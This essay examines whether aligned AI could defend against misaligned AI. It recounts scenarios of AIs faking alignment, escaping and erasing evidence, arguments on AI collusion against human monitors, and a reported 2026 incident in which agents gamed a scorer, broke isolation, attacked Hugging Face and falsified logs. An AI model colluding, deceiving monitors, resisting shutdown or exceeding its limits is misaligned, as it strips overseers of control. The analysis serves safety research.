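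OpenBrain therefore gives up speed for safety. In one month Agent-4 would have done almost six years' worth of ordinary research, while Safer-1 does less than two. By December, DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain recovers because the US President makes five other American companies sell it most of their chips, which gives it five times as much computing power as DeepCent. In February 2028 its new AI, Safer-3, speeds up research 200 times, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's AI. This lead is larger than it looks, because a month at 200 times the ordinary speed produces nearly 17 years of research, at least until progress levels off.

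By summer both sides have superintelligences. The American one, Safer-4, is aligned and more powerful. It suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned, but American diplomats can't convince the Chinese government of this. DeepCent-2 then secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and proposes a deal in which Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and can do more or less what it wants on Earth, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. They design a third AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement, and both countries replace their chips with ones that can run only that AI. In 2030, the AIs help overthrow the Chinese government.

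In the story, the aligned side has the more advanced AI and five times the computing power, but it makes peace by giving its opponent part of the universe, because trying to defeat it could have started a nuclear war. This suggests that a weaker defender might succeed without winning if it could make a fight damaging enough for the attacker to prefer a deal. But people give up little in the story's deal because DeepCent-2 doesn't care what happens on Earth. A stronger misaligned AI that wanted the Earth's land and energy would have less reason to leave people any, and a weaker defender would need some way to hold it to its promises.

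The slowdown ending also depends on good luck. OpenBrain can fall back to a weaker AI partly because Agent-4 lets people shut it down without resisting. AI Futures Project wrote the ending to show how humans would be most likely to stay in control after the same start, and does not recommend it as a plan. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the team's later proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

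AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario removes that piece of luck. Agent-4 foresees that OpenBrain may shut it down, and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The US government then has Agent-4 and Elara-3, a weaker AI from a rival company, test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 correctly becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has already removed the clearest evidence from its own records, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's. Human experts find the results ambiguous but think Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, which is enough for the President to order OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

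So a defender that starts about a month behind does well enough at detection, where it has the government's support and access to its opponent's records. But it does nothing to contain the copy in China, which nobody on its side knows about. Agent-4 sends its weights to computers around the world before the Chinese company freezes that copy, and publishes them in early November. Any government with enough chips can then run Agent-4.

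## Whether the defending AIs would stay on the human side

A defending AI could be only weeks behind the attacker in capability and still be useless to people, either because it is misaligned itself or because it sides with the attacker. People do fairly well under the secret deal between two AIs in *AI 2027* because one of the AIs is aligned. If both had been misaligned, they could have made a deal that left people with nothing.

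Many safety plans have one AI check another. For example, one AI writes the software for a power grid and a second searches it for hidden flaws. Such plans can work even if people don't fully trust either AI, as long as the second has no reason to hide what it finds.

### A bargain that people cannot join

Yudkowsky thinks these checks stop working once AIs can reason about each other's code. In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. Their different goals may not lead them to expose each other, because the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can tell from the designer's code that it will keep this promise, the checker gains more by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it.

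In a simpler version, the designer submits a design containing hidden code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. A superhuman checker would find this code and understand the offer, while people would see only a design that had passed inspection.

People can't make such bargains because they can't read a superintelligence's code well enough to know whether it would keep its word. Yudkowsky therefore expects that 20 superintelligences with 20 different goals would cooperate with one another but not with humanity. If they split the universe evenly, each would get 5 per cent, which is better than the nothing they would get if people eventually switched them all off.

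In an online discussion of this argument, a critic objected that AIs with different plans for the universe are rivals, so one of them might as well join people against another. The reply was that rivals can still have interests in common, since two AIs would both rather toss a coin for the universe than give people time to shut them both down. This shows that AIs could gain by combining against people, but not that it would be their best option. An AI might stay out of a plot if it expected the others to cheat or people to discover the plot, or if people could offer it something better.

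It also matters when AIs become able to make such bargains. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) predicts that AIs will take some time to adopt anything close to a single shared goal, because developers will probably not select for the necessary skills. People might have enough bargaining power to get some of their values into that goal, though the blogger is nervous about relying on this. The post also argues that AIs with one goal could still try out competing ideas about how to achieve it, so it rejects the hope that they would be as clumsy as Soviet central planners.

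### Drexler's answer

Drexler denies that advanced AIs would inevitably collude. He published his argument in his 2019 report, returned to it in 2022, and restates it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He thinks people can get trustworthy answers from AIs they don't trust individually if they arrange the AIs so that a plot would be hard to start and likely to fail.

Collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that can talk freely, deal with one another repeatedly and know that the others are in the same position. Drexler would reverse each of these conditions by using many AIs with different training and opposing tasks, and letting information pass between them only through a few channels. Each AI would answer a question without remembering earlier ones and know little about the wider situation. Any one of several critics could expose a bad answer, so collusion would work only if all of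 them took part.

Large tasks would go to a collection of AIs that works like a human organisation. Some AIs would propose competing plans, and others would look for flaws in them. People would choose a plan, specialised AIs would carry it out in small steps, and a separate group would monitor the work and report to people. Drexler says engineers have practical reasons to build systems this way anyway, since competing proposals and independent critics also catch honest mistakes.

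Having more AIs makes a plot more likely to be exposed only to the extent that they decide independently. Suppose 20 AIs must all keep a plot secret, and each has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is about 12 per cent. With 50 AIs it is about half of 1 per cent. But if the 20 are copies of one model with the same information, they may all decide alike, in which case the chance is 90 per cent. If they are four copies each of five models, and the copies decide alike but the models decide independently, it is 59 per cent.

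Commenters on Drexler's argument raised this problem of copies and pointed out that large language models also learn from much of the same text. Drexler agreed that copies should often count as a single source. He suggested that even copies would struggle to coordinate if they had no shared clock and could not pass on new information. Investigators could also run a copy offline many times from the same starting point to test whether it would lie under different conditions.

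Another commenter doubted that a larger group always makes a plot harder, arguing that dictators purge their inner circles because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. But a coup can succeed with only some of the circle, while a plot to pass off a false answer fails if one critic speaks up. Drexler's safeguard therefore works well for checking answers and less well when a few AIs could do serious harm without the rest.

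Drexler calls his case a "there-exists argument against a for-all proposition". He needs to show only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. This is a fair reply to anyone who says collusion is inevitable. But people who rely on a particular arrangement for their defence have to know that it prevents collusion.

Yudkowsky accepts that people could keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating, but doubts that such AIs could prevent anyone from building stronger ones. Drexler would have the weak AIs design and test defences in advance, as in his prepared world. Yudkowsky also dislikes the idea of training AIs to spy on one another, because it makes them think about minds and deception. He would feel safer, though still not safe, with one AI that thought only about engineering and set off an alarm if it began to think about minds.

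One commenter found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups of AIs but sided with Yudkowsky about two unrestricted superintelligent AIs. The commenter also wanted AIs to do work that people can check without trusting the AIs. For example, an AI might find a mathematical proof that a program has a certain security property, and a small, simple program could then verify every step. A clever AI would find the proof sooner, but it could not get a false proof accepted unless the verifying program had a flaw. This is the safest use of an untrusted AI, but it works only for properties that people can state exactly, and nobody can state "this plan will not harm people" that precisely.

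Drexler's restrictions also limit what a defender can do. An AI searching for an escaped rival has to remember where it has looked, share what it finds with other searchers and understand the situation. An AI without memory or free communication could advise the searchers or check their software, but it would be poorly suited to leading the search. Drexler does not think well-behaved AIs alone are enough for safety, since careless or malicious people could still build a dangerous one. He wants lasting defences, and regards progress in alignment as extremely important because it makes AI more useful for building them.

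### A guard without goals

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a way to remove the motive for collusion. Their "Scientist AI" would try to understand the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer instead of a confident guess. Bengio and his colleagues hope that such a system would have no goals of its own, and so no reason to collude.

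Besides helping with research, the Scientist AI could guard against harmful actions by other AIs. It would estimate the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and a simple rule would block the action if the estimate were too high. An attacker would have nothing to offer the Scientist AI in return for a low estimate.

The limit on risk would have to be very low, because agents take so many actions. Suppose the rule allows any action with up to a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, each at that limit, has about a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each day and a 97 per cent chance over a year. Most actions would fall far below the limit, but a misaligned agent could choose ones close to it. The guard would also have to consider whether a series of harmless-looking actions added up to a harmful plan.

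An honest guard can also be wrong. Yudkowsky points out that people in the thirteenth century could have studied the design of an air conditioner and still not understood why cold air came out, because they didn't know the physics. A guard that understood the world much less well than the agent might similarly approve a harmful plan because it didn't understand how the plan would work. The guard would need understanding close to the agent's, though not the agent's ability to act or gather resources, so the Scientist AI partly supports the claim that people need an AI of comparable power.

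A Scientist AI's main weakness as a defender is that it relies on agents submitting their actions for approval. A company can require this of agents on its own machines, but the escaped AI in the data-centre example will not comply. A Scientist AI could tell people where the escaped AI was probably hiding or which attack to expect, but they would have to act on the answer. If they connected it to tools and let it choose whatever action was most likely to stop the attacker, the combined system would be pursuing a goal, and they would again have to worry about how it did so. A guard without goals is therefore most useful for preventing an escape, and can only assist the defence after one.

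### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a large scale without permission. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to join an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

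OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting, and by the end of 13 July the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

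| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents set up the main message board |
| 11 to 13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 | OpenAI links the activity to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

The agents were trying to pass a test. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and they had worked out how to get the right answers by cheating. But they expected an automated scorer to also check how they got the answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

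This is not evidence that the agents were trying to take power from people. They broke into other computers to get information about a test, and when they discussed falsifying records of their actions, the reasoning investigators saw was about fooling the scorer, not people. But their methods were harmful even though their goal was trivial. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access and information that might be useful to the group, which an AI that wanted power would also do.

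The investigators' conclusions cover events only up to 13 July. Over the next six days, agents gained full control of a group of computers in OpenAI's own research network, which the investigation did not cover. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the investigators' report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

### How the agents came to cooperate

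The agents cooperated without reading each other's code or making binding promises. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Others looked for agents with little of their computing budget left and pressed them to take part. OpenAI thinks this behaviour grew out of training in which it taught agents to work together on shared tasks. If so, AIs might collude out of a habit of helping each other, well before they were clever enough to make the bargains Yudkowsky describes.

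The incident also bears on the conditions that Drexler thinks make collusion difficult.

| Drexler's condition | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Many participants | About 1,200 agents used the board |
| One defector can ruin the plot | Some agents refused, but the attack went ahead without them |
| Varied AIs with opposing aims | About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one model, and many had the same aim |
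| Restricted communication | OpenAI tried to isolate the agents and failed |
| Single decisions without a shared history | Many agents ran for days, and newcomers could read old messages |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | Agents shared what they had learned about the test and its scorer |

Most of Drexler's conditions were missing, so the incident doesn't refute him. OpenAI had not set the agents to check one another, and they gained nothing by exposing a cheat. But Drexler says developers can readily create his conditions, and OpenAI intended to isolate its agents, which is one of the most important. The agents got around the barriers by exploiting flaws that nobody had known about. A plan that relies on isolating AIs has to work even while they look for ways to communicate.

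Some agents refused to help. A few called the attack unethical and left, and some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. But of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in. One agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted an order to go ahead within six minutes, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A defending AI could likewise accept instructions from an attacker it was supposed to resist.

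In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. That is a personal judgement, but the concern is hard to dismiss, since these agents were far from superintelligent and OpenAI still took more than a week to connect them with the attack.

### AIs that monitor other AIs

The investigation depended on AI monitors. The researchers had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and only six days at OpenAI, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of the material. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran the same model.

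The monitors were fast but had poor judgement. Wijk and colleagues found that the monitors often adopted the point of view of the agents they were examining. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a misleading description. The monitor's account did not make the deception clear. When the researchers asked a second monitor to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how bad the behaviour was, because other agents had approved it.

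The researchers saw no clear sign that the monitors were lying, but they could not rule it out. The monitors may instead have been too ready to believe what they read. That could harm a defence just as much, because an attacker doesn't need a monitor to collude with it if the monitor accepts its excuses.

The records were not fully reliable either. In at least 96 of them, agents had falsified some of their own actions, so the record showed one command while the computer ran another. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful forgeries would have been harder to find.

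OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It was not using them on these tests, but it estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, although OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. The agents were also easy to catch because they discussed their plans openly. Wijk and colleagues note that agents eager to falsify their actions showed little interest in hiding their reasoning. An AI that knew people were reading its reasoning, and cared about that, might be much harder to catch.

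The same models behaved much better under other conditions. In a test that OpenAI created after the incident, their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT. This suggests that developers can do a lot to keep current AIs within bounds without making them less capable. But a model that behaves well in one setting may not in another, and a real attack would expose a defending AI to conditions that nobody had been able to test.

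### Repairing and withholding a defender

AI can also help correct misaligned AI. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had mitigated all ten alignment failures they were given. If AIs can do this reliably, developers could repair a potential defender much faster than human researchers could alone.

Ten out of ten is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the ten failures were typical, a method that worked 74 per cent of the time would succeed in all ten cases about once in twenty attempts. The automated researchers also had known failures to work on, whereas a defender that concealed its disloyalty would first have to be detected. Mitigating a failure also does not necessarily remove its cause. Yudkowsky expects many of the worst problems to appear only in AIs that are already dangerous.

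People can also decline to use an AI that fails its tests. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. That is a serious fault in a defending AI, which would need wide access to other people's computers and would have to stay within the limits of its permission.

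The decision shows that tests can find such a fault before release, and that a company will sometimes give up a product because of it. But withholding a model also weakens defence. If ability doubles every four months, a company that spends four months correcting its best model has to defend itself with a model half as able. An attacker that doesn't care whether its AI stays within bounds can use its best model immediately.

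## Defence at machine speed and the removal of people from decisions

A company with a loyal and capable defending AI can still lose its network if the AI has to wait for permission to act, because hostile software can spread through a network in seconds. After one such loss, the company will probably let its AI act without asking. Its rivals face the same choice, and each has more reason to hand over authority to its AI once the others have.

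Armed forces are under similar pressure. In 2016 Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate authority to machines only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber warfare. But he conceded that this restraint might not last against a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) cites him as evidence that a race for speed could end with machines deciding whom to kill.

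### Three arrangements

The owners of a defending AI can require a person to approve each action (*human in the loop*). They can let the AI act unless a supervisor vetoes the action (*human on the loop*). Or they can leave people out entirely once the AI is running (*human out of the loop*).

In the example below, an intruder starts on one machine and doubles the number it controls every minute until the AI responds.

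| Arrangement | What the AI does when it detects the intruder | Machines the intruder controls by then |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Asks, and gets an answer after ten minutes | 1,024 |
| A person can veto | Announces its response and acts a minute later | 2 |
| No person takes part | Acts at once | 1 |

A human veto over an AI's actions protects people only if somebody has time to use it. If the AI takes 200 actions a minute and a supervisor needs a minute to judge one, 199 of every 200 go ahead unexamined. The company may still say that a person is supervising the AI, though in practice the AI is acting alone.

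Defences against missiles and mortar shells have long been able to fire by themselves, because a crew might have no time to react. Altmann and Sauer call such systems automatic, since they repeat a few programmed actions in a setting their designers understand well. An autonomous weapon would select and attack targets by itself in surroundings that nobody had described to it in advance. An AI that defended people against a superintelligence would need that kind of freedom, because the superintelligence would not limit itself to attacks that the defender's designers had expected.

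### Five seconds in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the agencies that regulate American stock and futures markets, reconstructed what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to match 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell at great speed, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Because there were too few other buyers, the firms' computers traded contracts back and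 forth with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, while the price fell by 1.7 per cent.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, according to CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange. Buyers returned, and the price steadied and soon began to rise. The mutual fund's program, which had set off the fall, kept selling until about 2:51, so the pause helped even though nobody had found or stopped the program. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some people in the market do not accept this explanation of the crash.

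Nobody had to decide to pause trading that afternoon, because people at the exchange had set the rule beforehand. But other automatic pauses made things worse. Many firms' systems stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Together, these pauses took buyers out of the market for individual shares, and some shares sold for a penny while others sold for $100,000. The exchange's pause stopped everyone trading the contract at once, whereas the firms' pauses removed only the cautious firms. The automatic halt for the whole stock market was never triggered, according to Benzinga's *SEC Report*.

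A pause would do less against a hostile AI. The buyers came back because low prices gave them a chance to make money, but an attacker would use the time to prepare its next move. If it thought at 10,000 times human speed, a five-second pause would give it about 14 hours of thinking.

### A false alarm in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported that an American nuclear missile was heading for the Soviet Union, then reported four more. Soviet strategy called for an immediate counter-attack, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to judge whether the warning was real. He thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar had found nothing. He judged the alarm false and waited for confirmation, which never came. Investigators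 later found that the system had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

Petrov used knowledge that was not part of the warning system. Engineers could have programmed the system to ignore any attack by fewer than fifty missiles, but they would have had to think of this case first, and an enemy who learned the rule could have exploited it by sending forty-nine.

Petrov also had some time. Altmann and Sauer note that during the Cold War, ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, so people on both sides could double-check false warnings. The steepest part of the 2010 crash lasted about 15 seconds. In that time, Petrov could hardly have done more than follow his instructions.

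One good decision does not show that people usually decide well. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might also have doubted a warning of five missiles. People can only look back on false alarms that did not lead to nuclear war, so the record would show human restraint even if humanity had only been lucky.

### Accidental escalation between automated forces

Altmann and Sauer fear that armed drones could combine the speed of the 2010 crash with the stakes of 1983. In their example, the drone swarms of two hostile states are close to each other during a crisis. One swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket. Because waiting could mean losing its drones, it attacks within a fraction of a second, and the other swarm then has a real attack to answer. Neither side can test in advance how the two programs will react to each other.

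Programs can get into such loops without any hostility. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other's prices until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. No one bought it, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

The exchange could pause trading in 2010 because everyone who traded there had to follow its rules. No authority has that power over the United States and Russia, and a state that slows only its own forces puts them at a disadvantage. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst whom Altmann and Sauer quote, thinks winning a battle between swarms may depend more on having algorithms that coordinate well and react fast than on having the best drones. A commander who made his swarm wait ten seconds for a human check would give up much of the advantage of fast algorithms. According to a RAND commentary (2020), autonomous weapons would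 probably make a crisis between the United States and Russia more likely to escalate.

States could agree to keep people in charge, but would find it hard to check one another. A drone that needs a human order can look identical to one that doesn't. The difference may be a single software setting, which an army could change back minutes after an inspection. Altmann and Sauer suggest putting secure recorders in weapons, so that an international body could examine the records after a suspected breach. They would still prefer to ban autonomous weapons altogether.

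In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes. The agreement does not cover cyber defence, which Work gave as an example of where machines might need authority to decide.

### How far automated cyber defence has come

In August 2025 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. Organisers had planted most of the flaws so that the AI models could not have learned the answers in training. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest, describes about 143 hours of fully autonomous work, for which each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. The rules prohibited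 human involvement, according to Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results of all seven systems. The agency later corrected those results.

| Measure | Result in the final |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 of 63 (86 per cent) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 43 of 63 (68 per cent) |
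| Real, unplanted flaws found | 18 |
| Repairs for real flaws | 11 |
| Average time to submit a repair | 45 minutes |
| Average cost per task | About $152 |

A year earlier, in the semifinal, the systems had found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 per cent. That is rapid progress, but the systems left 20 of the 63 flaws in the final unrepaired. CyberScoop reports that all 11 repairs of real flaws were in Java software, and that the systems repaired none of the six real flaws in C.

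The scoring also penalised mistakes lightly. A system that was right only half the time on a task lost 6 per cent of its points for that task. That encouraged teams to experiment, but a hospital could not let such a system change its software unsupervised.

The systems also did not have to defend against an opponent. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, machines defended themselves against other machines. But *ATLANTIS* (2025), the later contest's winning team's account of its system, describes the 2016 contest as a proof of concept that used simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture. Neither contest tested whether a machine could defend a working hospital or power company against a capable attacker.

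People can still help. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared AI agents working alone with teams of people and AI. On one challenge, a mixed team solved the whole first part and got much further than any AI alone. Another mixed team, which only pasted the problem into the system, did no better than the AI agents alone. The people helped when they knew something the AI didn't, which may happen less often as models improve.

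In April 2026 Anthropic began giving defenders early access to its strongest models, and about 50 organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May they and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and repair them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that in August the company made Mythos 5, a later model, available to more defenders and set up a $35 million fund for open-source security.

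This gives defenders a head start, but it also increases the pressure to leave people out of decisions. Ten thousand flaws works out to 200 for each of the original partners. At 45 minutes each, an automated system could write all 200 repairs in about six days, but if an organisation's staff can check and install ten a week, they will need 20 weeks. An organisation that expects an attack next month may be tempted to install the repairs unchecked. Nobody would then notice if the AI had added a new weakness, by mistake or because it was disloyal.

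### What the law lets a defender do

A company can repair its own software freely, but it needs permission to chase an escaped AI through other people's computers. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) argues that this could be a major disadvantage for defenders. A misaligned AI can spread to every server it can break into, hire people with stolen money and manipulate others into helping. An aligned AI acts for people or organisations that are liable for what it does, so they may have to forbid it to enter the same servers. The paper suggests that the good AI LeCun expects to stop a bad one may have no legal right to do so.

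How much a defending AI could do would depend on who ran it.

| Who runs the defending AI | What it could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' systems | Few rights on anyone else's machines |
| Police | Stop an AI that is breaking the law, perhaps against its owner's wishes | Has to wait for a crime and stay within the country |
| Army | Act against foreign opponents | Normally cannot act against its own citizens, and may start a war |
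| Security service | Act secretly at home or abroad | Other states may retaliate if they find out |
| An AI that runs or closely advises the government | Whatever the constitution allows | May need a democratic mandate of its own |

The police could do little against an AI that gained power legally, for instance by persuasion. An AI's owner might also refuse to let anyone stop it, because he thought it was harmless or wanted it to take over.

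The defender also has legal advantages, which may include lawful access to money, staff and communication channels, public trust, and the cooperation of the authorities. If a court orders a cloud company to shut down a thousand rented machines, the defender does not have to break into any of them. In the 2025 post, otto.barten and Martin do not claim to know which side's advantages are greater.

Delay is part of the handicap, and governments can reduce it. In 2021 a US court let the FBI remove attackers' tools from hundreds of private computers without asking the owners first, but the permission came about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws the attackers were using. Legislatures could grant such permission in advance, though looser rules could themselves threaten citizens and would be hard to pass while most people did not take the danger seriously.

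### The authority a worldwide defender would need

To remove every delay, governments would have to let the defending AI into all important networks. It would need the right to search, disconnect or erase machines in any country without asking a person. A misaligned AI that wanted to take over the world would seek the same powers, which the defence is supposed to keep any AI from getting. If the defender turned out to be disloyal, it would already have this access, and an attacker that took control of the defender would gain it too.

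Even an honest mistake could do enormous damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Customers had given the company permission to update their machines. An AI with authority over far more systems could cause a worse failure, and might keep making changes while people were trying to understand what had gone wrong.

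Governments could try to reserve these powers for emergencies. But if people had to declare the emergency, the delay would return, and if the AI could declare it, the AI could have the powers at any time.

Breaking the law would not solve the problem either, because even a small breach by a powerful defending AI could anger the public. In the extreme case that otto.barten and Martin imagine, the backlash would be so strong that the AI would have to take over the world to keep operating.

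### Ways to limit that authority

Less drastic arrangements let an AI act quickly but restrict what it can do. In one, people approve certain actions in advance. The 2010 crash shows how this can go wrong. The mutual fund company had chosen the program and its 9 per cent rule, and in that sense had approved every sale, but it had not set the program to take account of price. For an earlier sale of at least the same size, it had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on the day of the crash. Advance approval is therefore safer when it includes limits at which the AI must stop and ask. But an attacker that learned the limits could plan around them.

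The case for acting without approval is strongest when a mistake would do little harm. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C the harm from acting on a false alarm, and L the extra harm from waiting if the alarm is real. Acting at once is better on average if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently if p is greater than C/(C + L).

If disconnecting an office network for an hour by mistake costs $20,000, and waiting during a real attack costs $2 million, the AI should act even if the chance of an attack is only about 1 per cent. If a mistake would cost as much as waiting, the AI should act only if the chance is above 50 per cent. Bombing a foreign data centre by mistake could start a war, and the harm would be so great that the AI would have to be almost certain of an attack to justify acting without a person.

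Reversible steps limit the harm from a false alarm. After the 2010 flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. A defender can similarly disconnect a machine instead of erasing it. But some steps only look reversible. A hospital can reconnect its computers but can't undo the harm to a patient whose treatment was late. An attacker could also exploit a defender that acts on weak evidence. If the AI cut off a network whenever it saw a 1 per cent chance of an attack, the attacker could shut down the hospital by looking slightly suspicious.

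Automatic pauses have a similar weakness, and they may also be too short. Advisers to the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might not be long enough after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A pause meant to let people decide would have to last minutes or hours. It would also have to stop the attacker, but an escaped AI running on its own machines could keep operating while everyone else waited.

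The most direct way to avoid the danger of worldwide authority is to give each defensive AI a narrow mandate. A bank's AI could disconnect any of the bank's machines without asking a person but have no access to the telephone network, which would have its own defender. A mistake by one AI would do limited damage, and an attacker that took over one defender would not control the rest. This protection would be weaker if the defenders were all copies of one model.

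The post by otto.barten and Martin includes a story in which separate defences work together. A logistics AI passes its safety tests and then secretly copies itself into other companies' systems. Independent monitors notice strange traffic and unusual use of computing power, other AIs forecast what might happen next, and people isolate the AI's main servers in time because it spreads slowly and the affected organisations cooperate. If it had copied itself within seconds to machines abroad that no defender was allowed to touch, the people in charge would have had to ask foreign governments for help and wait for an answer.

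## What can be done once a misaligned superintelligence exists

Most proposals aim to keep a misaligned superintelligence from existing and say little about what to do if one already does. How much harm is done by waiting for an aligned AI of comparable power depends on how far the misaligned one has already got. It may still be running only on its developer's computers. It may have escaped but still need networks and power stations that people control. Or it may have a decisive strategic advantage, which by definition means that people can no longer stop it.

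### Before it escapes

If an AI runs only in its developer's data centre, the developer can pause it, cancel the passwords and keys it uses to reach other systems, or cut the power. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes this as relatively straightforward technically, but much more difficult once the AI has spread to personal computers.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI runs across many machines, so even in a data centre, pulling a single plug would not shut it down. The software company MuleSoft has developed an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator stop one request, one agent or everything on a company's account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of today's agents, but a superintelligence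 might find a way around the switch that its designers never considered.

People also have to know when to use the switch, and a misaligned superintelligence has good reason to behave well while its makers can still turn it off. Anthropic tested its monitors ten times on 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and the monitors reliably caught only eight. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several more weaknesses. An AI that could work out which attacks the monitors miss would choose one of those.

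Someone then has to act on the alarm. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive one must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default, because a team that is unsure will still pause the agent. But an AI thinking at 10,000 times human speed would do about seven months of human thinking in that half hour. OpenAI wants shutdown to become fully automatic in severe cases.

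### After it escapes

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five things an escaped AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. People can try to deny it any of these. Their best opportunity comes just after the escape, when the AI still relies on computers that investigators can identify and has no backups elsewhere. But that is also when people are least likely to understand what is happening.

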